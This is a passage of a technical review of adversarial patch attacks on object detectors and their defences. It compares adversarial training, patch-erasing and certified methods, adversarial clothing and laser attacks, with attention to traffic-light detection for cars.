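MAT chooses the patch's position at random, but an attacker would look for the worst one. Two 2020 methods for image classifiers, by Wu and colleagues and by Rao and colleagues, searched for harmful positions during training. Metzen and colleagues describe Wu's method as adversarial training with patches made for individual images and placed, for example, where the input gradient is large. Training requires a lot of computation because the method creates every patch from scratch, and they consider its robustness to stronger attacks unclear.

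Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *PBCAT* why such methods are hard to transfer to detectors. An image for a classifier usually shows one object and needs one patch position, while an image for a detector may contain many objects, each with several possible positions. Rao's method runs the model several times to compare positions. If it tried ten positions for each of the seven traffic lights in an average DriveU image, it would need about seventy runs per search step. PBCAT avoids these repeated runs by placing a patch at random and using the gradient from a single pass to pick out its most sensitive parts.

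Another risk of training a detector with patches on or near objects is that it can learn to work out the true box from the patch. This can happen if the patch always sits at the same place relative to the box, so Li and colleagues randomize its position within the box. Similarly, if every traffic-light training image had a poster below every light, as in the attack by Pavlitska and colleagues, the detector might learn to predict a light above any poster. A safer training set would also include posters with no light above them and lights with no poster.

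When Li and colleagues doubled the patch size in training, robustness against various attacks fell significantly. They suspect that the larger patches destroyed too much information about the object, and that the model may not have had enough capacity to cope. Their patches lay on the objects, so the explanation may not apply to MAT's traffic-light patches, which left the lights fully visible. Still, their result means that training on the largest size that might occur isn't a simple fix for the mismatch between a 64-pixel training patch and a poster that grows in the image. A mixture of sizes seems more sensible, but it would need testing.

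### Repeated rounds on a newer detector

Detectors have changed a good deal since YOLOv3 came out in 2018. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of adversarial training on YOLOv10. They optimised a patch to hide people from the detector, trained the detector with that patch, optimised a new patch against the result, and continued for five rounds. During training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch. A much higher chance could teach the detector that the patch is part of a person and cause false detections.

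They ran the experiment in four versions. Each round produced either one new patch or three, and the detector trained either on the newest patches only or on all patches so far. They tested each detector on four patches from each round that were not used in training, and compared the results with those for plain grey squares of the same size. Without any patch, the original detector had an average precision of 0.59 for people, and grey squares alone lowered it to 0.52.

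Training with one new patch per round and no older ones gave poor results. The fresh patches lowered average precision by a further 0.10 on average, and by as much as 0.16. Every trained detector did better than the original against first-round patches, but patches from later rounds did much more damage than those from the first.

Training on three new patches per round helped, but the detectors lost some of their earlier robustness. A detector trained on the second round's patches did worse against first-round patches than the detector trained on the first round's, and the same happened in every later round. Training on all the patches so far removed this problem. Clean average precision stayed at 0.58 or 0.59 in the versions trained on one patch per round without older ones, so that training barely affected detection on ordinary images.

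Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches. Their result doesn't show that MAT would fail on YOLOv10. They kept each patch fixed while the detector trained for 100 epochs, which is closer to the older approach of training on a precomputed set, whose weakness MAT was meant to remove. They found that more patches and older patches both help, which agrees with the results for MAT's pool, but their detectors had to find people wearing the patch, a different task from finding lights some distance from it.

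Bayer and colleagues also tested the later patches on other YOLO detectors, which had not been used to make them, and found that they transferred better than first-round patches. A black-box test that uses only patches optimised on undefended models may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do, so testers should also include patches optimised on hardened models.

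## Removing patches from the image, and guarantees against them

Adversarial training changes the detector's weights. Most other defences leave the detector unchanged. They look for the patch and cover it before passing the image to the detector. This works with any detector, including one that somebody else trained. But the defence has to find the patch, and it may also cover a real object.

### How the defences look for a patch

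*Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021) trains a segmentation network to mark which pixels of an image belong to a patch, then extends the marked area to a full patch shape and blacks it out. *PAD* (2024) needs no training on patches. It looks for regions whose content has little to do with their surroundings and whose texture also differs, then outlines them with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.

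NAPGuard is a detector trained to draw boxes around patches, including ones that look like ordinary pictures. Adyolo adds "patch" to YOLO's list of classes, so one model detects both patches and ordinary objects.

Jedi relies on a property that most patches share, high entropy. For a small window of the image, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of pixels with brightness $v$. A window of even grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one in which all 256 brightness values are equally common has 8 bits. An optimised patch packs a lot of variation into a small area, so it stands out against a road or a coat, though less so against leaves. Jedi marks the high-entropy regions, uses a neural network to complete their shape, and fills them in from the edges with nearby colours. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels instead, and Zmask looks for unusually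 strong activations inside the network.

NutNet and DIFFender use generative models. NutNet splits the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Training makes the autoencoder rebuild ordinary images well and everything else poorly, so a badly distorted block probably contains a patch. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators. It uses one text prompt to find the patch and another to repaint the area.

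Feature-norm clipping (FNC), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't touch the image at all. Inside the network, each position in the image has a feature vector, and a universal patch tends to produce vectors that are much longer than normal and drown out the rest. FNC shortens them:

$$f \leftarrow f \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert f \rVert}\right)$$

With a limit $c$ of 10, a vector of length 50 shrinks to length 10 and keeps its direction, while a vector of length 8 is unchanged. The patch still has some influence, but it can't outweigh everything else.

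### One benchmark for eleven defences

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences, not including FNC, on the same person-detection benchmark, using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. They combined each of 1,000 photographs of people with 94 patches to make the benchmark's 94,000 images. Eight of the attack methods supplied a patch for every detector, and the other five supplied six patches in total.

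The table covers the nine defences without a mathematical guarantee. It shows each one's average precision (AP) for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The last column is the lowest AP for any detector and attack in the main results.

| Defence | What it looks for | AP, no patch | Mean AP, attacked | Lowest AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Blocks that it rebuilds badly | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
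| PAD | Regions unlike their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patches as objects | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt pixel changes | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Patches as an extra YOLO class | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Patch pixels | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Strong activations | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Differences found by a diffusion model | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

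The best three defences are within one point of each other on the mean, and they recover roughly three quarters of the loss caused by the patches. NutNet's main advantage is its minimum, which is about 9 points higher than NAPGuard's and 15 higher than PAD's. But it loses 3 points on images without a patch, where NAPGuard loses almost nothing.

Averaging results over detectors can hide cases where a defence made detection worse. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, with an AP of 65.1%. Its AP fell to 63.7% with NutNet and 56.5% with DIFFender. NutNet also lowered YOLOv7's score on clean images by more than 8 points. If a detector is already fairly robust, covering the wrong parts of the image can hurt detection more than the attack does.

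The minima are also higher than they should be. Zheng and colleagues report lower scores elsewhere in the same work, so the minima seem to cover only the eight attacks that had a patch for every detector. SAC's lowest AP in the main results is 20.6%, but it fell to 4.2% against a patch called AdvCloak. Adyolo's lowest is 26.6%, but it fell to 8.2% against a patch designed for T-shirts. Including these patches would not change the minima of the best three defences, because they all kept an AP above 50% against the ones they faced.

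Some defences also work against fabrication attacks. Zheng and colleagues pasted a patch that imitates a person into scenes without people, so a high AP means the attack worked. Undefended YOLOv2 scored 35.4%. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six detectors tested, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1% or less. SAC only halved it on YOLOv2 and raised it on SSD from 3.0% to 7.0%. These results may matter more for traffic lights than the main table does, because false lights were the larger problem for Metzen and colleagues' undefended detector.

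At least one of the leading methods, PAD, is too slow for driving. It takes about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. SAC was the fastest defence in the benchmark, and NutNet was among the fastest.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of patches. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of the same defences on people with 11 patches they chose themselves. Averaged over those patches, Faster R-CNN scored 69.5% without a defence and 69.2% with NutNet. NutNet had come first in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, where it raised the same type of detector from 46.4% to 84.0%. In the newer study, PAD reached 87.0%, and SATED, the study's own new method, reached 92.3%. Jing and Wang also developed PAD, so it would help if a group with no method of its own in the comparison confirmed the results. Neither study supports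 the claim that one eraser is best in general.

SATED, an example of where this research is heading, gives a multimodal language model, which processes both images and text, a written description of patches. The model lists suspicious regions and checks whether each one fits the scene. Another model then outlines the patch, and an image generator repaints the area. None of the models needs training on patches, but running three large models one after another would probably be too slow for the frame rate of a car's camera.

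### Why finding the patch is not enough

Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard marked the patches most accurately by a wide margin, but NutNet, which was only average at this, protected the detectors best. Their results for T-SEA patches help explain why. The overlap between the marked area and the real patch was similar for PAD (24%) and SAC (21%), but PAD raised AP by 37 points and SAC by only 12.

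The overlap score does not distinguish between marking too much of the image and marking too little. PAD tends to mark the patch along with a good deal of background, while SAC tends to mark only a small area inside the patch. The part of the patch that SAC leaves visible can still disrupt the detector, whereas a person in the foreground can usually still be detected after some background is erased. Pixel removal that extends beyond the patch therefore leads to better person-detection scores than removal that leaves part of the patch visible.

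Jing and colleagues measured how much the defences erase by mistake. They counted an image as affected if the wrongly marked area was larger than 10% of the correctly marked patch area. Across three patches, NutNet affected between 95% and nearly 100% of the images, and PAD between 88% and 93%. More than half of the pixels each defence marked did not belong to a patch. The wrongly erased areas included faces and shop windows. Yet on clean images, Faster R-CNN's score for people was 97.0% with either defence and 97.1% without, so the usual check for side effects would not have revealed this damage.

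The fill that the defence paints over the patch may also matter, but the two studies disagree. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice made little difference overall, though black worked slightly better than grey and repainting the area gave mixed results. With SATED, repainting beat black by 1.5 to 13 points, depending on the patch. The results may differ because SATED, unlike older methods, analyses the scene before writing the instructions for its repainting.

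### Natural-looking and unfamiliar patches

Some attacks use an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, for example of a dog. Most defences helped little against these patches. SAC changed AP by at most 0.2 points, and even PAD raised it by only 10 to 13 points, compared with the 37 points it added against the T-SEA attack.

These gains are small partly because the natural-looking patches were weak attacks. Without any defence, the detectors still had an AP of 71% to 73%, so if the average clean score of 92.7% is the ceiling, there were only about 20 points to recover. PAD recovered 50% to 62% of them, not much less than the 66% it recovered against T-SEA. SAC and NAPGuard did fail, however. SAC marked practically none of the dog-shaped pattern, and NAPGuard recovered 76% of the loss from T-SEA patches but only 13% of the loss from one type of natural-looking patch.

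Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency between natural-looking and noisy patches, which counts against the usual explanation that natural-looking patches have less fine detail and so blend into the background. They did find that the two groups were far apart on a standard measure of similarity between sets of images, and they conclude that the defences had learned what typical patches look like and missed the ones that looked different.

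Retraining supports this. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own collection of patches and report an average gain of 15 points. One extreme case, SAC's jump from 4% to 71% against AdvCloak, raises this average, and the median gain over the 21 comparisons was 8 points. More importantly, all three defences also improved against AdvCloak and the T-shirt patch, which were not in the new training set, although Adyolo remained poor at 22% and 38%.

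More training data doesn't always help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on Apricot, an older and much smaller collection of photographed patches, its AP against the same two unfamiliar patches fell by about 8 and 9 points.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, studied the simpler task of deciding whether an image contains a patch. Features from VGG16, an older convolutional network, gave at least 97% accuracy on COCO photographs when the same patch appeared in training and testing. Features from a vision transformer generalised better to unfamiliar patches. Kumar and Agarwal also added camera-like noise to images. A small classifier, ResNet-18, was right on 30% of images with a patch and on 2% to 3% of those with a patch and noise. Their comparison does not include noise alone, so part of that drop may be unrelated to the patch. The result is still a reason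 to test patch defences on grainy night images as well as clear ones.

### Attackers who know about the defence

All the scores so far come from patches optimised against the detector without a defence. This is a worst case, as Zheng and colleagues call it, only if the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. They therefore also ran adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, and many of the defences became much less effective.

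The attacks differed between defences. Adyolo and NAPGuard provide usable gradients, so the researchers added the defence's output to the loss and optimised the patch to evade the defence while still fooling the detector. For LGS, they made the patch smoother. For five others, including SAC and NutNet, they reused the original developers' adaptive attacks. PAD's segmentation model prevents it from providing a usable gradient, so they tried to make the patch resemble its surroundings.

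SAC was easy to bypass, PAD was largely unaffected, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet. Gradient masking could explain the results for PAD and DIFFender, so a better attack might still succeed. The same doubt applies to SATED. Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack had almost no effect on it, but its language model passes its output on as text, which blocks gradients.

Jedi and Zmask resisted for a more convincing reason. A patch has to lower its entropy to evade Jedi and stop producing extreme activations to evade Zmask, and both changes weaken the attack. Neither defence was strong to begin with, though, as their mean scores against ordinary patches were below 60%.

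### The printed test

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 photographs of them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at different angles and under five levels of light. The attack weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch roughly straight on, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles.

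Most defences that worked on digital images also worked on these photographs, and LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patches well. PAD erases generously, which works well as long as the object is spared, but in these photographs it often mistook people for patches and erased them, so it lost its lead and fell behind many of the others.

Each of the 30 patches has only 18 frames, spread over all distances, angles and light levels, so the results for any single condition rest on few images. Nine metres is also a short distance for a traffic light. The benchmark leaves out patterns that cover a person's clothing, which Zheng and colleagues name as future work. Li and colleagues report that their adversarial training improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences under one such attack.

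### What a certified defence proves

The proof behind a certified defence holds against adaptive attacks too, provided that the patch stays within the stated limits.

ObjectSeeker, the method of Xiang and colleagues, draws vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time. If the line doesn't cross the patch, one of the two masked images contains no part of the patch, so the attacker can't influence what the detector finds there. ObjectSeeker's proof is based on this. The method adds the boxes from the masked images to those from the full image, after removing duplicates.

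To certify an object, the tester checks every position the patch could take. The object is certified only if, for each position, at least one masked image is free of the patch and still gives a correct box. The tester doesn't need to run an attack, since the pattern on the patch makes no difference once it is covered. ObjectSeeker can run without knowing the patch's size or shape, but the tester needs both for the proof, because a larger patch leaves fewer lines that miss it and covers more of the object.

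*DetectorGuard* describes an older method with a weaker guarantee. It runs a second network beside the normal detector to check each part of the image for signs of an object. Each feature in this network depends on only a small part of the image, so a small patch can corrupt only a few features. If the second network finds an object where the detector reports nothing, the system raises an alarm. *DetectorGuard* proves that an attacker can't hide a certified object without setting off the alarm. In a car, the alarm would at least prevent the system from trusting the detector blindly, but it doesn't identify the colour of the light. An attacker might also want only to trigger the alarm in every passing car.

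Xiang and colleagues report that ObjectSeeker's certified robustness was two to six times that of earlier work, with a drop of about 1% in performance on clean images. The larger drawback is computation. Zheng and colleagues used 30 lines in each direction, which produces 120 masked images per picture, each needing an extra run of the detector. For a camera at 15 frames per second, that would be 1,800 extra runs per second. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of patches, because the method has to cover combinations of positions.

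In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard had APs of 69.2% and 68.5% on YOLOv3 against a single T-SEA patch, while NutNet had 87.4%. With two patches, both certified defences lost less than half a point. These figures are ordinary AP against one attack, and ObjectSeeker's certified recall could be far lower. NutNet's certified recall is zero because it comes with no proof. The benchmark therefore measures how much ordinary performance a user gives up for a guarantee, but not how much the guarantee covers.

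*PatchCURE* (2024) aims to make certified defences both more accurate and faster. Researchers normally compute certified scores on clean test images with known answers, but a system on the road has to judge images that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) is meant to certify such images after deployment. *SpaNN* (2025), a defence without a proof, addresses scenes with several patches. It looks for them at a range of saliency thresholds, so it doesn't depend on one fixed setting.

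### Erasing near a traffic light

The two comparisons of erasers are mostly about people, who fill a large part of the image. A traffic light is much smaller and, by the criteria these defences use, looks a lot like a patch: it is compact, with bright, saturated colours and sharp edges, and often looks nothing like the sky or trees behind it. PAD erased people standing in plain view, and erasing far fewer pixels could remove a traffic light.

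Low resolution makes this worse. Zheng and colleagues scaled all images to 416 by 416 pixels. Shrinking a Bosch road image to a width of 416 pixels reduces the average light from 11 by 23 pixels to about 4 by 7, or fewer than 30 pixels in total. An eraser that marks an area slightly larger than a poster would completely cover the light above it. Working at full resolution would help but take longer.

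Erasing patches can make results worse in road scenes too, when the patch is small. Jing and colleagues also attacked a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a collection of images from city streets, and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. With a patch of 150 by 300 pixels, the undefended network scored 55.4%. NutNet lowered the score to 52.3% and Jedi to 51.7%, while PAD made no difference, and SAC and SATED raised it by 3 and 7 points. With a patch four times as large, all five defences helped. The averages don't show what happened to the traffic lights in these images.

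One way to protect small objects is to clean only the part of the image that contains them. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) does this for signs with harmful light patterns projected onto them. Its system, SafeSign, works on a cropped picture of the sign, so there is little else to erase by mistake. It repairs the picture by combining several views from the moving car, and it raised the accuracy of three recognition models by 54.8% on average.

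Using other frames to fill in an erased region would be harder with traffic lights. A stop sign looks the same in every frame, so one frame can supply what is missing from another, but a light may change from green to red between them. An image generator that repaints a damaged light could even fill in a lamp of the wrong colour. A car with a map could turn off patch removal in regions where it expects a light, but a poster on the pole would probably lie within the same region and be left in the image too.

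ObjectSeeker has a similar difficulty with a poster directly under a light. The poster is wider than the light, so a vertical line that blanks out the whole poster also removes the light. Only a horizontal line can separate them. With 30 horizontal lines in an image 720 pixels high, the lines are about 23 pixels apart, which is the height of an average light, so the nearest line above the poster will on average cut off the lower half of the light. The green lamp is at the bottom of a vertical signal, so green lights would be affected first. Three times as many lines would reduce the loss to a few pixels but would need 360 detector runs per image.

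If an eraser removes a light together with the poster below it, the detector misses the light instead of mislabelling it, which is less dangerous for a car with a good map. But the eraser also runs at every junction without an attack, where losing real lights would make the car brake for no reason or depend on its map alone. A test for traffic lights should therefore start with clean images and report recall before and after erasing, separately for each colour and for small and large lights.

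## Whether robustness to patches carries over to other physical attacks

Detectors on the road can face attacks that a patch test doesn't include, such as a much larger poster, clothes covered in an adversarial pattern, or a laser shining into the camera. Robustness transfers if a defence built for one kind of attack also works against another. The table shows the threat each defence was built for and the threats researchers tested it against. A dash means the studies discussed here don't cover that combination.

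| Defence built for | Larger patches | Adversarial clothing | Light and sensor attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, by limiting extreme features (FNC) | Benefit gone when the edge grows by half | Fails | – |
| Patches, by finding them in the image | Erasers did better on larger patches in one road-scene test | Fails | Finds a printed patch that a laser activates |
| Square patches, by training | – | Fails, but gave no robustness to patches either | – |
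| Universal patches, by meta adversarial training (MAT) | Stays ahead of other training methods | – | – |
| Faint noise over the whole image, by training | – | Works until the attacker adapts | – |
| Patches and faint noise together, by training (PBCAT) | – | Best result so far | – |
| Light projected onto signs, by image repair (SafeSign) | – | – | Works on four kinds of light |

### Why robustness might or might not transfer

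A good score against small patches does not guarantee robustness to other physical attacks. A larger pattern disturbs more of the network's features at once. A pattern on fabric may have smoother or more regular detail than the patches an eraser can recognise. Clothes also cover most of the person, so an eraser that finds the whole pattern removes the person with it, and a detector that has learned to ignore one disturbed area has little undisturbed body left to use. Some light attacks only add a coloured stripe across the picture, with no pattern on any surface.

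On the other hand, many of these attacks probably exploit the same weakness, networks' heavy reliance on small local features. A detector that uses evidence from the whole object should resist many kinds of attack, including some that its developers didn't foresee. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that adversarial training often does poorly against attacks that were missing from the training, but that training on faint noise has helped against several other threats.

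### Unfamiliar patterns and larger patches

A defence trained on one patch may work less well even on other patches. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple classifiers to recognise a patch. These were almost perfect on the patch they had seen, but on nine unfamiliar ones in COCO photographs, the best combination of network and classifier averaged only 79.9% accuracy. Camera-like noise lowered that combination's accuracy by another 5 to 6 points. Accuracy on the other nine patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch.

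They also found that patches made for image classifiers did little harm to object detectors on clean images. YOLOv8's mAP fell from 36.7% to 33.4%. With noise added, it fell to 15.9%, but they again gave no figure for noise alone.

Zhang and colleagues studied patch size using FNC, the defence that shortens unusually long feature vectors inside the network. They chose it because its rule doesn't depend on how large the patch is. Each person in the test photographs carried a square patch, whose edge was increased from 0.2 to 0.3 times the diagonal of the person's box. For a box 100 pixels wide and 300 high, the patch grows from 63 to 95 pixels across, or from 13% to 30% of the box's area.

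At the smallest patch size, Faster R-CNN with FNC kept an average precision (AP) of at least 53% against every patch tried, compared with 37% for the undefended detector. Enlarging the non-adaptive patches, which were optimised on the undefended detector, made little difference, and AP stayed above 60%. But patches optimised against the detector and FNC together became much more damaging as they grew. At the largest size, FNC no longer gave any significant benefit, which tests using only non-adaptive patches would not have shown.

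All the patches had the same resolution, 300 by 300 pixels, so the extra damage came from the larger area, not from more adjustable pixel values. Larger patches probably do more damage because FNC limits the length of each feature vector but not the number of positions where a patch can influence the features. A big patch can stay within the limit at every position and still outweigh the rest of the person.

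A poster's edges become 50% longer in the image as a car approaches from 15 m to 10 m. However, the result covers one defence on one detector, and other defences may behave differently. Metzen and colleagues' MAT classifier kept its lead on patches somewhat larger than those it was trained on. In Jing and colleagues' road scenes, erasers helped more against the larger of two patches, perhaps because a large patch is easier to find.

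### One outfit against nine defences

People don't normally carry a board larger than their body, so Zhang and colleagues put the pattern on clothes, which can cover a similar area without looking as strange. They optimised the pattern on a 3D model of a person, using 376 background pictures, and tested it on 130 others. They attacked Faster R-CNN and FCOS, a single-stage detector, each with nine defences.

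Five of the defences (FNC, LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard) filter features or look for patches in the image. IDBD looks for patches using entropy and abrupt pixel changes. APE looks for unusual features inside the network and clips them only in the suspicious area. UDF adds a trained frame around the image. The ninth defence was adversarial training with noise that covers the whole image and changes each pixel by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The model had not been trained on patches, so its results show how far robustness to noise carries over to clothing attacks.

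In the digital test, the undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 88.5% for people in clothes with a random texture and 0.03% for people in adversarial clothes. No defence kept its AP above 6%. Most failed even against a pattern optimised on the undefended detector. Only noise training and FNC did well enough against that pattern to need an adaptive attack, which cut their APs to 6.0% and 0.9%. On FCOS, the highest AP with any defence was 6.7%.

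SAC also performed poorly on the harmless random texture, lowering Faster R-CNN's AP for people wearing it from 88.5% to 48.5%. SAC probably misclassified the pattern as a patch and blacked out part of the person.

The researchers printed the patterns on cloth and had it made into shirts and trousers. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle while a camera filmed them from 4 m away. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for two of the four outfits. ASR is the share of frames in which the detector missed the person at confidence and IoU thresholds of 0.5. The researchers optimised the first pattern on the undefended detector alone, and the second on the undefended, noise-trained and FNC-defended detectors together.

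| Defence on Faster R-CNN | ASR, first outfit (%) | ASR, second outfit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Noise training | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 98.4 |

Noise training worked well against the first outfit, even though the detector had never seen a patch or an adversarial shirt in training. This protection failed when the attacker took it into account. The attack success rate rose to 65% with the second outfit and to 77% with a third that was optimised on the noise-trained detector alone.

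The second outfit also worked much better than the first against two defences it wasn't optimised against. The ASR rose from 25% to 70% with IDBD, and from 28% to 83% with LGS. An attacker who doesn't know exactly which defence a system uses may therefore still succeed by optimising against a few different ones.

SAC and NAPGuard had the same ASR as the undefended detector with all four outfits, which suggests that they made no useful change to any frame. Both look for regions that resemble known patches, and an entire outfit apparently doesn't resemble one. Jedi had the highest AP of the nine against the second pattern in the digital test, at 17%, but ranked only fifth in the physical test. The researchers suspect that its digital result depended on unrealistic rendering.

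Defences did best when the camera saw the person from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. From the front, the second outfit succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence. Most defences did better as the person moved away, but noise training did worse. The researchers attribute this to noise training's weakness on small objects, which would be a serious drawback for traffic lights.

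These rates are less precise than their decimal places make them look. All percentages in the full table are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames, or 64 per person. Neighbouring frames are similar, and two people of similar age and height are a small sample. Even the best defence failed in about two thirds of the frames, though, so the main finding doesn't depend on small differences. The finding applies more directly to pedestrians than to traffic lights, because the lamps emit their own light and covering them with a pattern would hide the signal.

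### Training on patches and faint noise together

Li and colleagues tried to protect a detector against both patches and clothing with a single training method, PBCAT. Small patches alone don't prepare a detector for patterns covering a whole body, and enlarging them in training had made robustness worse. PBCAT therefore combines strong changes in a small area with very weak changes everywhere:

$$x_{adv} = x + M \odot \delta_p + \delta_g, \qquad |\delta_p| \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad |\delta_g| \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

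Here $x$ is the training image with colours from 0 to 1, $\delta_p$ is the patch, and $\delta_g$ is the noise over the whole image. The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch applies and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch can change a colour by up to 25% of its range, and the noise can change it by less than 2%.

To make the mask, PBCAT picks a random square in an object's box, divides it into 64 cells, and keeps the 32 cells where the detector's loss is most sensitive to the pixels. The square's edge is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, so the kept cells cover about the same area as the 0.2 patch in the FNC test. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector also trains on many objects without one.

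PBCAT adds a modest amount of training time because one pass through the network provides the gradients for the weights, the patch and the noise. On eight graphics cards, Faster R-CNN took 44 hours to train with PBCAT and 34 hours with faint noise alone.

The researchers trained on COCO and then tested person detection with white-box adaptive attacks. The patch test used AdvPatch, a standard attack that places a square on each person. They also tested two clothing attacks, both rendered on a computer. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the clothes, and AdvCaT arranges its colours to look like ordinary camouflage. The table gives AP for people with Faster R-CNN.

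| Training | AdvPatch (%) | AdvTexture (%) | AdvCaT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT did best in all three tests, and it only lowered AP on ordinary photographs of people from 96.2% to 95.4%. Noise training came second against clothing, even though it was designed for a threat that is hard to produce in the physical world.

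The row for square patches doesn't show whether robustness to patches transfers to clothing, because the detector trained on them had no such robustness. Its AP against patches was slightly lower than with standard training. The training didn't work, possibly because of the limit on how much the patch could change each colour. A detector trained successfully on patches would be a fairer test. MAT was an obvious candidate, but Li and colleagues left it out because they regarded it as a method for classifiers. Metzen and colleagues had also used it to train a traffic-light detector.

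Erasers provide better evidence that robustness to patches may not transfer. SAC had an AP of 57.1% against AdvPatch, almost the same as noise training, but against AdvTexture, which is worn as clothing, SAC scored 0.3% and noise training 30.5%.

Adding square patches to the faint noise raised AP against patches by 17 points but lowered it against both clothing attacks. Only the version that selected the most sensitive cells improved all three scores. When the researchers picked half the cells at random instead, AP against AdvTexture was just 14.2%. How the patch is built in training apparently matters as much as whether training includes one.

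The gains were uneven on other detectors. On FCOS, noise training lowered AP against patches from 53.9% to 29.9%, while PBCAT raised it to 58.0%. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, noise training left AP against both clothing attacks at about zero. PBCAT reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture. The researchers did not test YOLO, the most common basis for traffic-light detectors, because PBCAT needs a network already adversarially trained on a large image collection, and none was available for YOLO.

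PBCAT's AP against AdvTexture is 60.2% in the main results but 63.3% in two of the tables that test its components. The lower figure fits the reported gain of 29.7 points over noise training. The text also describes SAC as the best patch defence that doesn't use adversarial training, but Jedi's AP in the table is higher, at 64.4%. Neither error changes the overall result.

More importantly, the clothing attacks may have been too weak. The study with printed clothes used a noise-trained Faster R-CNN from the same earlier work, and an adaptive pattern cut its AP to 6.0%. The corresponding figures in Li and colleagues' tests are 30.5% and 39.6%. The pattern in the clothes study could take any colour at any point, whereas AdvTexture has to repeat and AdvCaT has to look like camouflage. Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT against that less constrained pattern, so its worst-case AP may be well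 below 56%.

The physical evidence for PBCAT is also limited. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT groups, and it found the people in most frames, while the undefended detector often missed them. But the clothes in the videos came from earlier studies and had not been optimised against PBCAT. The noise-trained detector also did well against such clothes, with an ASR of only 5%, but an adaptive outfit raised the ASR to 77%. Testing PBCAT with a printed outfit optimised against it would show whether it has the same weakness.

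It would help if another group ran that test. The clothes study and the PBCAT study share three authors, one of whom also worked on both clothing attacks and the noise-trained detector. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it means the attacks, defences and evaluations aren't independent.

### Lasers and stickers on the camera

Some attacks interfere with the camera instead of changing the scene. Most digital cameras read their sensor row by row, so a laser that flickers at the right rate brightens only some rows and leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, Rolling Colors, that used lasers of different colours in this way to disturb traffic-light recognition. Such a stripe can change a lamp's apparent colour even if the attacker places nothing near the lamp. A defence that looks for a compact patch with clear edges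 may not detect it.

L-HAWK combines a laser with a printed patch. The patch is harmless until a laser stripe appears in the image, so the attacker can choose which car to affect. In an indoor test, three image classifiers correctly recognised a computer mouse with the patch in view, but labelled it a traffic light when a green stripe appeared. Liu and colleagues suggest that the stripe resembles a feature of traffic lights.

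Of the light and sensor attacks discussed here, this is the only one tested against defences built for patches. SentiNet, PatchGuard and PatchCleanser detected at least 99% of the activated patches but less than 5% of the inactive ones. The high detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show that patch detection works against light attacks in general, because this attack still uses a printed patch. A harder test would use patches optimised to evade these defences. The researchers consider all three methods too slow for real-time use.

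Adversarial training reduced L-HAWK's success rate from 94% to 42%, but lowered the model's mAP from 45.4% to 34.5%. Altering the input image before recognition reduced the success rate only to 69% and lowered mAP even more.

The attack's headline success rate of 92% against a moving car is hard to compare with other figures. It averages the results for hiding objects and creating false ones, and counts only the best 50 consecutive frames in a video of about 300. With the best 150 frames instead, the success rate for making Faster R-CNN detect a false object fell from 50% to 17%.

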